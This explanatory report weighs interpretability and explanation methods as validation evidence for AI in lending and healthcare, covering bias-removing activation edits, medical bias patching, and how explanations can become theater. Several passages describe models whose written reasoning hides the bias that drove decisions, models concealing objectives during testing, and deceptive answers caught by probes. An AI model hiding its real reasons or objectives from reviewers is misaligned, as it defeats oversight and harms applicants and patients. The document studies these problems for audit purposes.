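The best test so far of reducing discrimination by changing a model's internals comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview, and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. One dataset consisted of real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender.

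Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models tested with a short, generic prompt. When the researchers added a real company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the bias persisted after they removed it.

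Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. A bank that reviewed only the drafting model's stated reasons for a recommendation could miss the same kind of problem.

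Their fix starts with the difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer, which they rescale to a direction u of length 1. They then change every activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1, so applicants at 3.5 and −3 would both move to 1. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers do this for both race and gender, at every layer and token.

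This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The result is more convincing than most in this field because the researchers found the directions using invented scenarios and then tested them on real résumés with different prompts. Deleting the names would not have been enough, because the models also favored Black candidates when the résumés were anonymous but listed an affiliation with either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The same edit greatly reduced that gap too, even though it was based on names rather than colleges.

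The fix lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the version of Gemma 3 that Tripathy and Buckmann used. Deleting the directions, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, had damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

MMLU also does not measure whether a model picks good employees. The researchers had no record of how the candidates performed at work, so they could show that the edited models treated the groups more equally, but not that the models made good hiring decisions. A lender would need to check whether the edited model still predicted default. The study covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to the open models.

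### Patients' sex and race

Deciding what to remove from a medical model is harder, because sex and race sometimes matter to a diagnosis. About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, so a model that ignored sex would lose useful information. But when Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked the language model OLMo to invent patients with the disease, 94% were women (*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, 2025).

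To find where the model represented sex, the researchers ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied an activation for the last word into a run about multiple sclerosis, at the point where the model read the disease's name. The patch did not work at normal strength, but when they doubled the activation's strength at layer 18, all of the patients the model invented were men. Race was harder to change, and they had to patch several neighboring layers at once to get a better result. This suggests that information about race is more spread out.

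They then tried a more realistic task, using summaries of 1,000 real hospital stays by women with anxiety. They removed words that revealed the patient's sex, patched in "male" or "female", and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for patients patched as female than for those patched as male. When they patched in race instead, it answered yes 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones.

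The researchers also ran a much simpler test in which they just stated the patient's sex or race in the prompt:

| Comparison | Gap with patching | Gap when the prompt states it |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black patients compared with white patients | 8.25 points | 4.3 points |

For sex, patching added almost nothing to what the simple test found. For race, it produced a larger gap than the simple test did, which might support the researchers' argument that some biases do not appear when a prompt mentions race openly. But the patching figure is an average over four versions of the prompt that gave quite different results, and the simple test used only one version. A hospital could run the simple test on any model it uses, including a rented one, and should probably start with it.

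The researchers measured the gap between groups and did not compare the answers with later diagnoses, so neither test shows which answers were right. They also asked the model to rank possible diagnoses for two teaching cases. Changing the patient's sex moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in one case, and changing race moved it by 0.08 places in the other. Both differences were statistically significant, but one case for each change is not enough to predict the effect on other patients.

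### An unexpected association in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, two members of the same team (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) later used sparse autoencoders to study two versions of Gemma 2 with hospital discharge notes. They first looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

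The text that activated this feature was more informative than the feature's score. It included "African American", as expected, but also mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and time in jail. When the researchers increased the feature's activity, the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 80 points for the larger one. Doing the same with features for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

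This example shows how examining a model's internals can lead to a useful test. A hospital might not have thought to check whether its model associates Black patients with violence. The steering experiment supports the association, and the researchers found similar associations in a larger model from OpenAI. But the same team did all of this work using notes from one hospital, so an independent replication with another hospital's notes would make the finding much stronger. The steering was also artificial, so the hospital would still need to test whether patients' race affected the model's answers in normal use.

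The study also gives validators a reason to distrust ready-made feature labels. One feature had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", based on general internet text, but in the hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new labels based on clinical text.

They then tried to reduce the bias. In a simple task, they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared removing the race feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

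| Condition | Original model | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better in all three cases. It worked much less well on more realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether a patient in a medical scenario should get pain medication. Removing seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one made no difference to the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two, for example from 0.51 to about 0.46 on the model's raw scale. Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse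 it overcorrected and raised the scores of white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be mixed with medical information. If so, removing all the information about race could also remove facts a doctor needs.

Ahsan and Wallace's result seems to conflict with the hiring study, where instructions failed and an internal edit worked. One possible reason is that Karvonen and Marks edited a whole direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features from one layer, though removing features from five layers did not help either. The tasks were also different, and a résumé probably contains less information that is both connected to race and relevant to the decision. These two studies can't show which explanation is right, so a bank or hospital would have to compare instructions and internal edits on its own model and task.

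### How close are these experiments to models in use?

In the mortgage experiments, a language model made the lending decisions. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that this is not standard practice and present it as a worst case. Tripathy and Buckmann point out that language models also tend to predict default less well than established models on tabular data. Banks are more likely to use language models to extract information from documents and pass it to another model. A racial bias in the language model could still affect the final decision, but the mortgage experiments did not measure by how much.

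*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression remains the standard method in regulated consumer lending. It cites a comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles improved AUC by 3 to 5 points. Mechanistic interpretability methods do not apply to regressions or tree ensembles.

The transaction model would be closer to the network in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026). Mamba is a type of neural network that, like a transformer, processes sequences. The paper suggests that features in a financial model may represent patterns over time or market conditions, whereas a language model's features often correspond to particular words. Market data differ greatly from the data in a customer's bank account, so a method that worked on one would need a new test on the other.

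The chest tube experiment by He and colleagues is more relevant to the X-ray model than any of the language model studies. But the researchers chose the tube in advance, so they did not show that internal analysis would have found the shortcut if nobody had suspected it.

Anyone can download the language models in these experiments, except for the commercial models in the hiring study, whose internals the researchers could not examine. Most of the downloadable models have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their availability and small size make the experiments easier to repeat, but the results may not hold for larger or newer models. Results differed even between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are about the same size.

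These papers are research demonstrations, not validation files or device submissions. Golgoon and colleagues state that they had not developed a language model for the compliance tasks they describe, and in 2025 Tatsat and Shater wrote that mechanistic interpretability was not yet widely adopted. Published research shows only part of what companies do, because banks rarely release their validation files and device makers keep much of what they submit to regulators confidential. A bank or manufacturer could use the methods from these studies, but it would have to produce results from its own model and data.

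## Which requirements can the evidence meet, and which can it not?

The table assumes that a bank or device maker has studied its own model's internals, compared its probes with controls, confirmed its interventions on new cases and kept good records. It compares the resulting evidence with eleven things that supervisors, device regulators, the law or clinicians may require. "Meets" would mean that internal evidence is enough by itself, and "supports" means that it strengthens a case but other evidence is also needed.

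| Requirement | What it involves | Best internal evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Showing that the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose | Interventions, confirmed by input tests, that show which patterns drive the output | Supports |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing outputs with what later happened | None | Does not address |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checking that the model still works as conditions change | A probe that raises alerts, or a regular test for a known shortcut | Supports |
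| Effective challenge | Critical review by independent experts who can force changes | Interventions that the validators design and run themselves | Supports |
| Vendor models | Understanding and checking a product whose internals the vendor may withhold | Tests by the bank or an independent specialist on the vendor's network | Supports, but only with access |
| Reasons for refusal | Giving one applicant the specific, principal reasons | An intervention on that applicant's run, translated into a fact about the account | Supports |
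| Discrimination testing | Comparing groups and finding the source of any disparity | Probes and interventions that trace a disparity to a proxy | Supports |
| Clinical performance | Measuring accuracy on the intended patients | None, though interventions may suggest subgroups to test | Does not address |
| A clinician's independent review | Letting the clinician check the basis for a recommendation | None that a clinician could use | Does not address |
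| Model updates | Showing that a changed version is still safe and accurate | The same internal test, repeated on each version | Supports |
| Technical documentation | Describing the system's general logic and design | A tested summary of the main mechanisms and its limits | Supports |

Internal evidence doesn't fully meet any of these requirements. It comes closest on conceptual soundness, because the Federal Reserve accepts interpretability measures where a review of theory would be impractical. If tests showed that the transaction model raises its risk estimate when salary payments stop, a credit officer could judge whether that makes sense. But conceptual soundness also covers the choice of data, and the model's activations can't show whether three years of records from salaried customers are a good basis for lending to freelancers.

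Effective challenge depends more on people than on any type of evidence. If the developers report a circuit, the validators have to challenge that too. The circuit helps them only if they can rerun the interventions on data from customers they choose, and delay the launch if the results differ.

The best evidence for a refused applicant still comes from changing a fact in her account and rerunning the model, and an intervention on the model's internals can suggest which fact to change. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME may inform a lender's review of its refusals but don't establish legal sufficiency by themselves, and the same is surely true of a circuit.

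Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) are more optimistic in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They propose building models with separable parts and permanent logs of internal states. Auditors could then trace an output to a circuit, insurers could assess that circuit's robustness, and buyers could require traceability in contracts. This might justify better verdicts for some future models. However, Sengupta et al. report no trial of the idea and accept that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale.

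### Why the evidence falls short

The biggest gap is that a network's internals contain no record of what later happened to the borrower or patient. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods of predicting default on 14 datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on a huge collection of tables that needs no retraining for a new loan portfolio. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best tree ensemble.

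Yet TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, an error of that size would mean 142 more defaults than the bank expected. A validator can find this error by comparing the average predicted default probability with the actual default rate. An analyst who studied only the activations would not find it, because the error is a difference between the predictions and the actual defaults. The bank could correct it by recalibrating the predictions, without changing the network.

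A manufacturer can commit to detecting 90% of collapsed lungs, but there is no agreed standard for how faithful a circuit must be, or for how to measure it. Lan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented audit. The auditors check a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. They reproduce the study's results and find its test cases realistic, but notice that it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the gap between the raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. They reject the study's claim, although the rest of the study was sound.

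Mahale's proposed pass mark does not solve this, because it measures agreement between analyses rather than accuracy.

Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models that anyone can download. Ordinary performance tests have an advantage here because they don't require analysts to identify the mechanisms. If the X-ray model misses 8% of collapsed lungs in a good sample, that figure includes the errors from every mechanism the network used.

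Access is a more practical obstacle, since vendors often keep their models' weights and activations private. Some vendors are developing tools to study their own models, and Anthropic has built the J-lens, which reads concepts that its Claude models seem to hold internally before they answer. American Banker's *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit* cautions that the J-lens is not yet a production-grade governance tool for banks, and that other companies' models may not have the same internal structure. A bank that rents its drafting model from another vendor therefore can't rely on Anthropic's findings.

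Even when validators have full access to a model, an update can make a finding obsolete. In Lan and colleagues' example, auditors first record the exact weights, random seeds, hardware, code and test cases so that they can tell real differences from accidental ones. Validators can repeat an old test after an update, but the new version may store the same information in another layer or have learned a different shortcut.

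Many validators also lack the expertise to judge this evidence. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written claim about a circuit against ten criteria. A sample claim passed eight, including tests for necessity and sufficiency, but failed two because it gave no evidence that the circuit was stable across random seeds or alternative ways of trimming it. A validator could use the tool to find missing tests, but it checks only whether the write-up contains the evidence, so someone would still need to judge whether the experiments were sound.

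### A validation entry for the transaction model

The transaction model receives data on where customers shop, but not their addresses. Suppose validators worry that it infers which neighborhoods customers live in and uses them as a proxy for race. They list 60 ZIP codes where most residents are Black or Hispanic. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The validators first train a probe on layer 6 to detect whether a customer lives in a listed ZIP code. It is right 84% of the time in a test sample where guessing would score 50%. When they give each ZIP code a random label and retrain the probe, it scores 57%. The network therefore contains information about location, though it may not use that information.

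Next, they take 600 recent applicants from the listed ZIP codes and shift the network's activations for each one along the probe's direction, to the average for applicants from elsewhere. The predicted chance of default falls by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Equally large shifts in random directions change it by only 0.2 points. This suggests that location affects the score, but the edit may also have removed information about income or put the network into a state it would never normally reach.

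To check, the validators change the inputs to the unaltered model. In each of the 600 accounts, they replace the local shops with similar shops in other areas and keep every date and amount the same. The predicted chance of default falls by 1.5 points on average, and 54 applicants (9%) move from refusal to approval. Replacing the shops with others in the same area changes only 3 decisions.

The developers might reply that location is a fair predictor because people in those areas default more often than their finances suggest. That is a question for outcomes analysis. The validators look at 4,000 past borrowers from the listed ZIP codes, none of whom were in the training data. The model predicted 240 defaults, but only 184 occurred, so it overstated these borrowers' risk by 1.4 points. (The records can't show how refused applicants would have done.)

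The developers then remove the shops' location codes and retrain the model. Some supermarket chains operate in only one region, so the shops' names could still reveal where a customer lives, and a new probe is right 66% of the time. But when the validators repeat the shop replacement on 600 new applicants, only 4 decisions change. The retrained model predicts 191 defaults among the past borrowers, much closer to the true figure, and its AUC on a separate test sample falls only from 0.781 to 0.778.

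The validators could write "the model does not use location", but this would be a poor claim because it sets no limit that a test could exceed. A more useful entry would include enough detail for a reviewer to reject it:

| Part of the entry | What the validators write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Where customers shop has no material effect on personal loan decisions |
| Model | Version 3.3, with the exact weights on file |
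| Population | Applicants from the 60 listed ZIP codes, January to June 2026, with at least six months of transactions |
| Test | In 600 randomly drawn accounts, replace local shops with similar ones in other areas |
| Tolerance | No more than 6 decisions change |
| Baseline | Replacing shops with others in the same area changes 2 decisions |
| Result | 4 decisions change |
| Grounds for rejection | More than 6 decisions change when an independent reviewer draws another 600 applicants |
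| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or sooner if the bank retrains the model, changes its merchant data or offers the loan to a new group |

The tolerance comes from the 2% limit that the bank chose before the test. If 6 or fewer of 600 decisions change, the validators can be 95% confident that the rate of changed decisions in the whole population is below 2%. An acceptable model could still fail a repeat test by chance. If the true rate were 4 in 600, about one repeat in nine would produce more than 6 changes, so the reviewer should test a larger sample after a narrow failure.

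The entry does not mention layer 6. The probe and the intervention helped the validators choose what to test and belong in an appendix, but the claim relies on the input test, which anyone who can run the model can repeat. If the validators had thought from the start to replace the shops, they could have found the problem without looking inside the network.

The claim also doesn't rule out other proxies for race, such as the timing of wages, so the bank still has to compare approval rates between groups.

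### Why not use a model that people can read?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks most of this work should be unnecessary. She argues that lenders, hospitals and courts should use models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few whole-number points. She says these often predict about as well as neural networks or large tree ensembles when the data is well prepared and the inputs are meaningful.

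Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but in data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses was about as accurate. Complexity also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

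Rudin also objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. A perfectly accurate explanation would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. Interventions avoid part of this objection because they test the network itself, but a circuit is still a simplification of the network.

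Baesens and colleagues provide a recent test of how much accuracy a lender might lose. They compared average AUCs when data or defaults were scarce. (The rows use different sets of data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

| Condition | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 customers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of customers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
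| 0.25% of customers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The regression did clearly worse than both alternatives when 15% of customers defaulted, but it slightly beat CatBoost when defaults were very rare. It also had almost no average bias in its predicted default rates. These results weaken Rudin's claim but don't refute it. Logistic regression is only one of many interpretable models, and she argues that the main advantage of such models comes from letting developers spot problems and improve the data, which a comparison on fixed datasets can't measure.

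Researchers are also trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces a model with one curve per input. A validator could plot each curve and check, for example, that predicted risk falls as income rises.

Rudin has tidier inputs in mind than raw transactions, but developers could turn the transactions into inputs such as "days since the last salary payment". Mechanistic analysis might suggest which inputs to create, and Rudin accepts that opaque models can be useful for discovering patterns in this way. If a regression with the new inputs did as well as the transaction model, the bank could use the regression and would no longer need a circuit.

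Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A bank could adopt the weaker rule now as part of its benchmarking, and should probably do so before paying for mechanistic analysis.

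An interpretable alternative to the X-ray model would be harder to build, because individual pixels mean little by themselves. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but a manufacturer would have to show this for its own device. In a real case of the portable-machine shortcut that she cites, researchers noticed that a neural network was using the word "portable" printed on X-rays. She argues that even an ordinary explanation method would have exposed this shortcut. That is plausible for a printed word, which a heatmap could highlight, but a slight difference in texture across the whole image would be much harder to see.

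### Hsu's case for actionability

Rudin's solution doesn't work for the drafting model, because no short list of rules can write a credit memo. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, proposes an alternative in *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025). He argues that banks should organize their use of generative AI so that they can fix it when it goes wrong, instead of trying to understand how it works inside.

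When risk managers understand why a conventional model failed, they can fix it. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, a Risk.net article that makes the same case, gives the example of a model that estimates a bank's possible trading losses. If the model fails a test against actual losses, risk managers can trace the failure to something specific, such as out-of-date market data. They can't trace a language model's failures in this way. The fault may also lie outside the language model, which is usually only one component of a larger system that searches documents, filters answers and uses other software.

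In a later article, *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Hsu recommends having the model write out its reasoning, breaking a task into a fixed series of prompts, and, for systems that act by themselves, recording each decision and each use of a tool.

He illustrates the series of prompts with an investigation into possible money laundering. The bank uses ten prompts instead of one that asks whether a transaction is suspicious. The model summarizes the transaction, marks each item on a list of warning signs as true or false, gives a risk score, proposes innocent and criminal explanations, lists missing information about the customer, and eventually recommends whether to file a report. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can find the step that failed and rewrite that prompt.

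This would work well for the drafting model. The bank could first ask it to list every lawsuit in the loan file with a page number, then to write the memo, then to check that the memo mentions each one. If a lawsuit was missing from the memo, the credit officer could see from the list whether the model had failed to find it or had dropped it later. The method doesn't require access to the activations, so it would also work with a rented model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly expects compliance for multi-step systems to depend more on reconstructing their inputs, actions, approvals and results than on their written reasoning.

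Hsu admits that written reasoning may not match what the model computes, that long series of prompts can be fragile and open to manipulation, and that records can be incomplete. The first problem affects one of his own prompts, in which he asks the model for the five main drivers of its risk score, with percentage weights. A language model will supply percentages, but they may be unrelated to how it computed the score.

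His approach also depends on someone noticing the failure. A lawsuit missing from a memo is easy to spot once the borrower loses in court, but if the model described Black applicants' finances slightly more negatively than other applicants', each memo might look fine by itself. The approach also helps little with the transaction model, which outputs a single number and has no written steps to inspect.

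Before the 2026 guidance excluded generative AI, Hsu wanted supervisors to make clear that banks need not explain how a black-box model works internally. Banks differ widely in the controls they choose. Risk.net's *Risk Management* page reports that only two of the 13 banks it surveyed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validate language models by default.

Orgad and colleagues share Hsu's emphasis on action but deny that people must choose between actionability and interpretability. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They argue that ordinary tests can detect failures but cannot identify their causes. Knowing the cause could let developers fix one component instead of retraining the whole model and risking new problems.

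They also set a demanding standard by saying that an internal method should do better than simpler options such as changing the prompt or training the model a little more. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at controlling what language models do. Hsu is right that internal analysis would usually waste money when the bank has already noticed a fault and can fix it with a new prompt.

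### When internal evidence finds faults that tests miss

The best argument for looking inside a model is that it could reveal faults that nobody has noticed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one, however many tests are run. They consider behavioral tests sufficient for checking limits on bias and robustness, and don't think mechanistic methods are mature enough to detect hidden objectives by themselves.

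By that account, behavioral tests should be enough for much of the work on the transaction and X-ray models. But behavioral tests can also miss an accidental shortcut. If every portable X-ray in the test data shows a sick patient, a network that detects the machine could get the same score as one that detects the disease. The manufacturer could tell them apart by collecting portable X-rays of healthy patients, but only if it suspected a problem. Probes and interventions might reveal that the network is sensitive to image texture and give the manufacturer a reason to collect those images.

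This is most likely to work under three conditions. The test data must lack the cases that would expose the fault, since otherwise an ordinary test would take less work. The fault must leave a trace on inputs the analysts have. The analysts must be able to recognize that trace and confirm it with a new test. The feature that linked Black patients with violence in the hospital notes came close to meeting all three conditions, though the researchers confirmed its effect only by steering.

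Seth and Sankarapu cite two encouraging results for language models. In a blind contest to find a model's hidden objective, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. In another experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In both cases the investigators had access that independent reviewers usually lack, and the contest teams knew what type of fault they were looking for. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose that AI companies extend their voluntary testing agreements to include probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training.

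Some faults would escape both kinds of testing. Suppose the radiologists who labeled the X-ray model's training and test images had missed the smallest collapsed lungs. The model would learn to ignore these cases and still score well against the faulty labels, and an analyst would find no suspicious mechanism inside it. The manufacturer would discover the problem only by checking the labels against a more reliable source, such as CT scans of the same patients.

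## When does an explanation become theater?

An explanation becomes theater when it satisfies a reviewer without giving true or usable information about the model. If the reviewer settles for a comforting explanation, nobody will find a fault in the model, even if internal analysis could reveal it.

Sometimes the explanation is false. A heatmap from the X-ray model might highlight the lung even though the network relies on image texture. Other explanations are true but useless, such as telling a loan applicant that "components in layers 8 to 10 drive the score". *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog essay, partly blames researchers for never properly settling what an explanation should do. Someone may also choose an explanation because it is reassuring. Suppose a bank runs five explanation methods on the transaction model and files only the chart that puts income at the top. The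 chart may be an accurate output of its method, but the reviewer learns very little from it.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

A saliency map is a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backward. A network with random weights can't recognize anything, so its maps should look different. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

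In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so the networks could only memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a person could easily take as a sign that the network had recognized it. A method like this would probably outline the lungs on every X-ray, whatever the network had learned.

The test is weak when an image contains only one object, because even a useless map will tend to highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a fairer version, in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another, so the maker of the X-ray model would need to test its heatmaps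 on X-rays.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

LIME and SHAP depend on altered inputs, which are often unrealistic. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by combining a biased model f, a harmless model ψ, and a detector that guesses whether an input is a real record or an altered one:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real people get the biased model's decisions, while the explanation method mostly receives the harmless model's outputs. In one experiment with data on 1,000 German borrowers, the biased model f decided by gender alone, and the harmless model ψ used the size of the loan payments relative to income. LIME ranked the loan payments as the most important input in 91% of the test cases. The attack on SHAP moved gender out of first place in 85% of cases, although the combined model matched the original biased decisions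 only 80% of the time.

This trick requires a dishonest developer. A validator who compared approval rates for men and women would notice the bias immediately, but one who looked only at the explanations would probably miss it.

Partial dependence plots have a similar weakness. To plot the effect of age, the method gives every customer the same age, say 19, and averages the predictions, so the average includes 19-year-olds with decades of driving history. Huang and Hooker, in *When AI Transparency Backfires*, describe research in which they and a colleague changed an insurance model's predictions for such unrealistic combinations. The plot then looked neutral on age, while predictions for real customers barely changed.

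A company can also "fairwash" a model by presenting a simpler, fairer one as its explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searches for short rule lists that match a model's decisions but treat groups more equally. They tried it on a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model's rate of "high earner" predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditor might well accept that level of agreement, even though the rule list hides more than half of the model's gap.

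The first results suggested that these rule lists matched the model slightly less well for new people, which might have helped auditors catch them. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading explanations could carry over to people outside the original group, and even to other models. It concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

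### When explanation methods disagree

Honest analysts also have to choose between explanations when methods disagree about the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 had often seen this happen. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One measure was the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If SHAP and LIME each list five inputs and three appear on both lists, agreement is 60%. A stricter measure counts an input only if it has the same rank on both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, agreement on the stricter measure was below 10% for most pairs of methods.

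The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

This lets a company pick the explanation it prefers. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank favors one demographic group without justification. It could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favored group.

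*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. The bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But a validator can't treat agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right if developers trained the model to produce it.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

Bad explanations do more harm when users can't recognize them. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* that people tend to use their own expectations to fill in what a heatmap leaves out. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the network responded to the same shadow she noticed, but the map doesn't show which feature of that area affected the output. They recommended relying on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions.

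Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of explanations for AI predictions in a randomized study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not prevent the decline.

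These explanations exposed the fault by showing that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had the information they needed but did not use it well enough to recover from the models' errors. They were answering a survey and might have been more careful with real patients, though they would also have had less time.

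Evidence from other studies is mixed and often weak. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and since the map always came last, the surgeons might have improved slightly just by looking again. In another study, 118 people preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change to get a different result. They reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction, but they were not medical experts, and being satisfied with an explanation does not mean a user is right.

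*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In those cases, an explanation that only made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI would have improved accuracy just as much.

Sometimes a developer would do better to admit that nobody can explain the model. Price (2025) argues in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* that simpler, interpretable models are necessary where procedural justice is at stake, but that in many medical systems better performance might justify giving up some understanding. On this view, the maker of the X-ray model could drop the heatmaps and rely on a good clinical study.

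Companies may still be reluctant to do without explanations. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that they regarded accuracy and legal compliance as essential, while ease of understanding strongly affected whether people adopted a tool. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to make explanations easy to follow, whether or not they are correct.

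### Reasons written by language models

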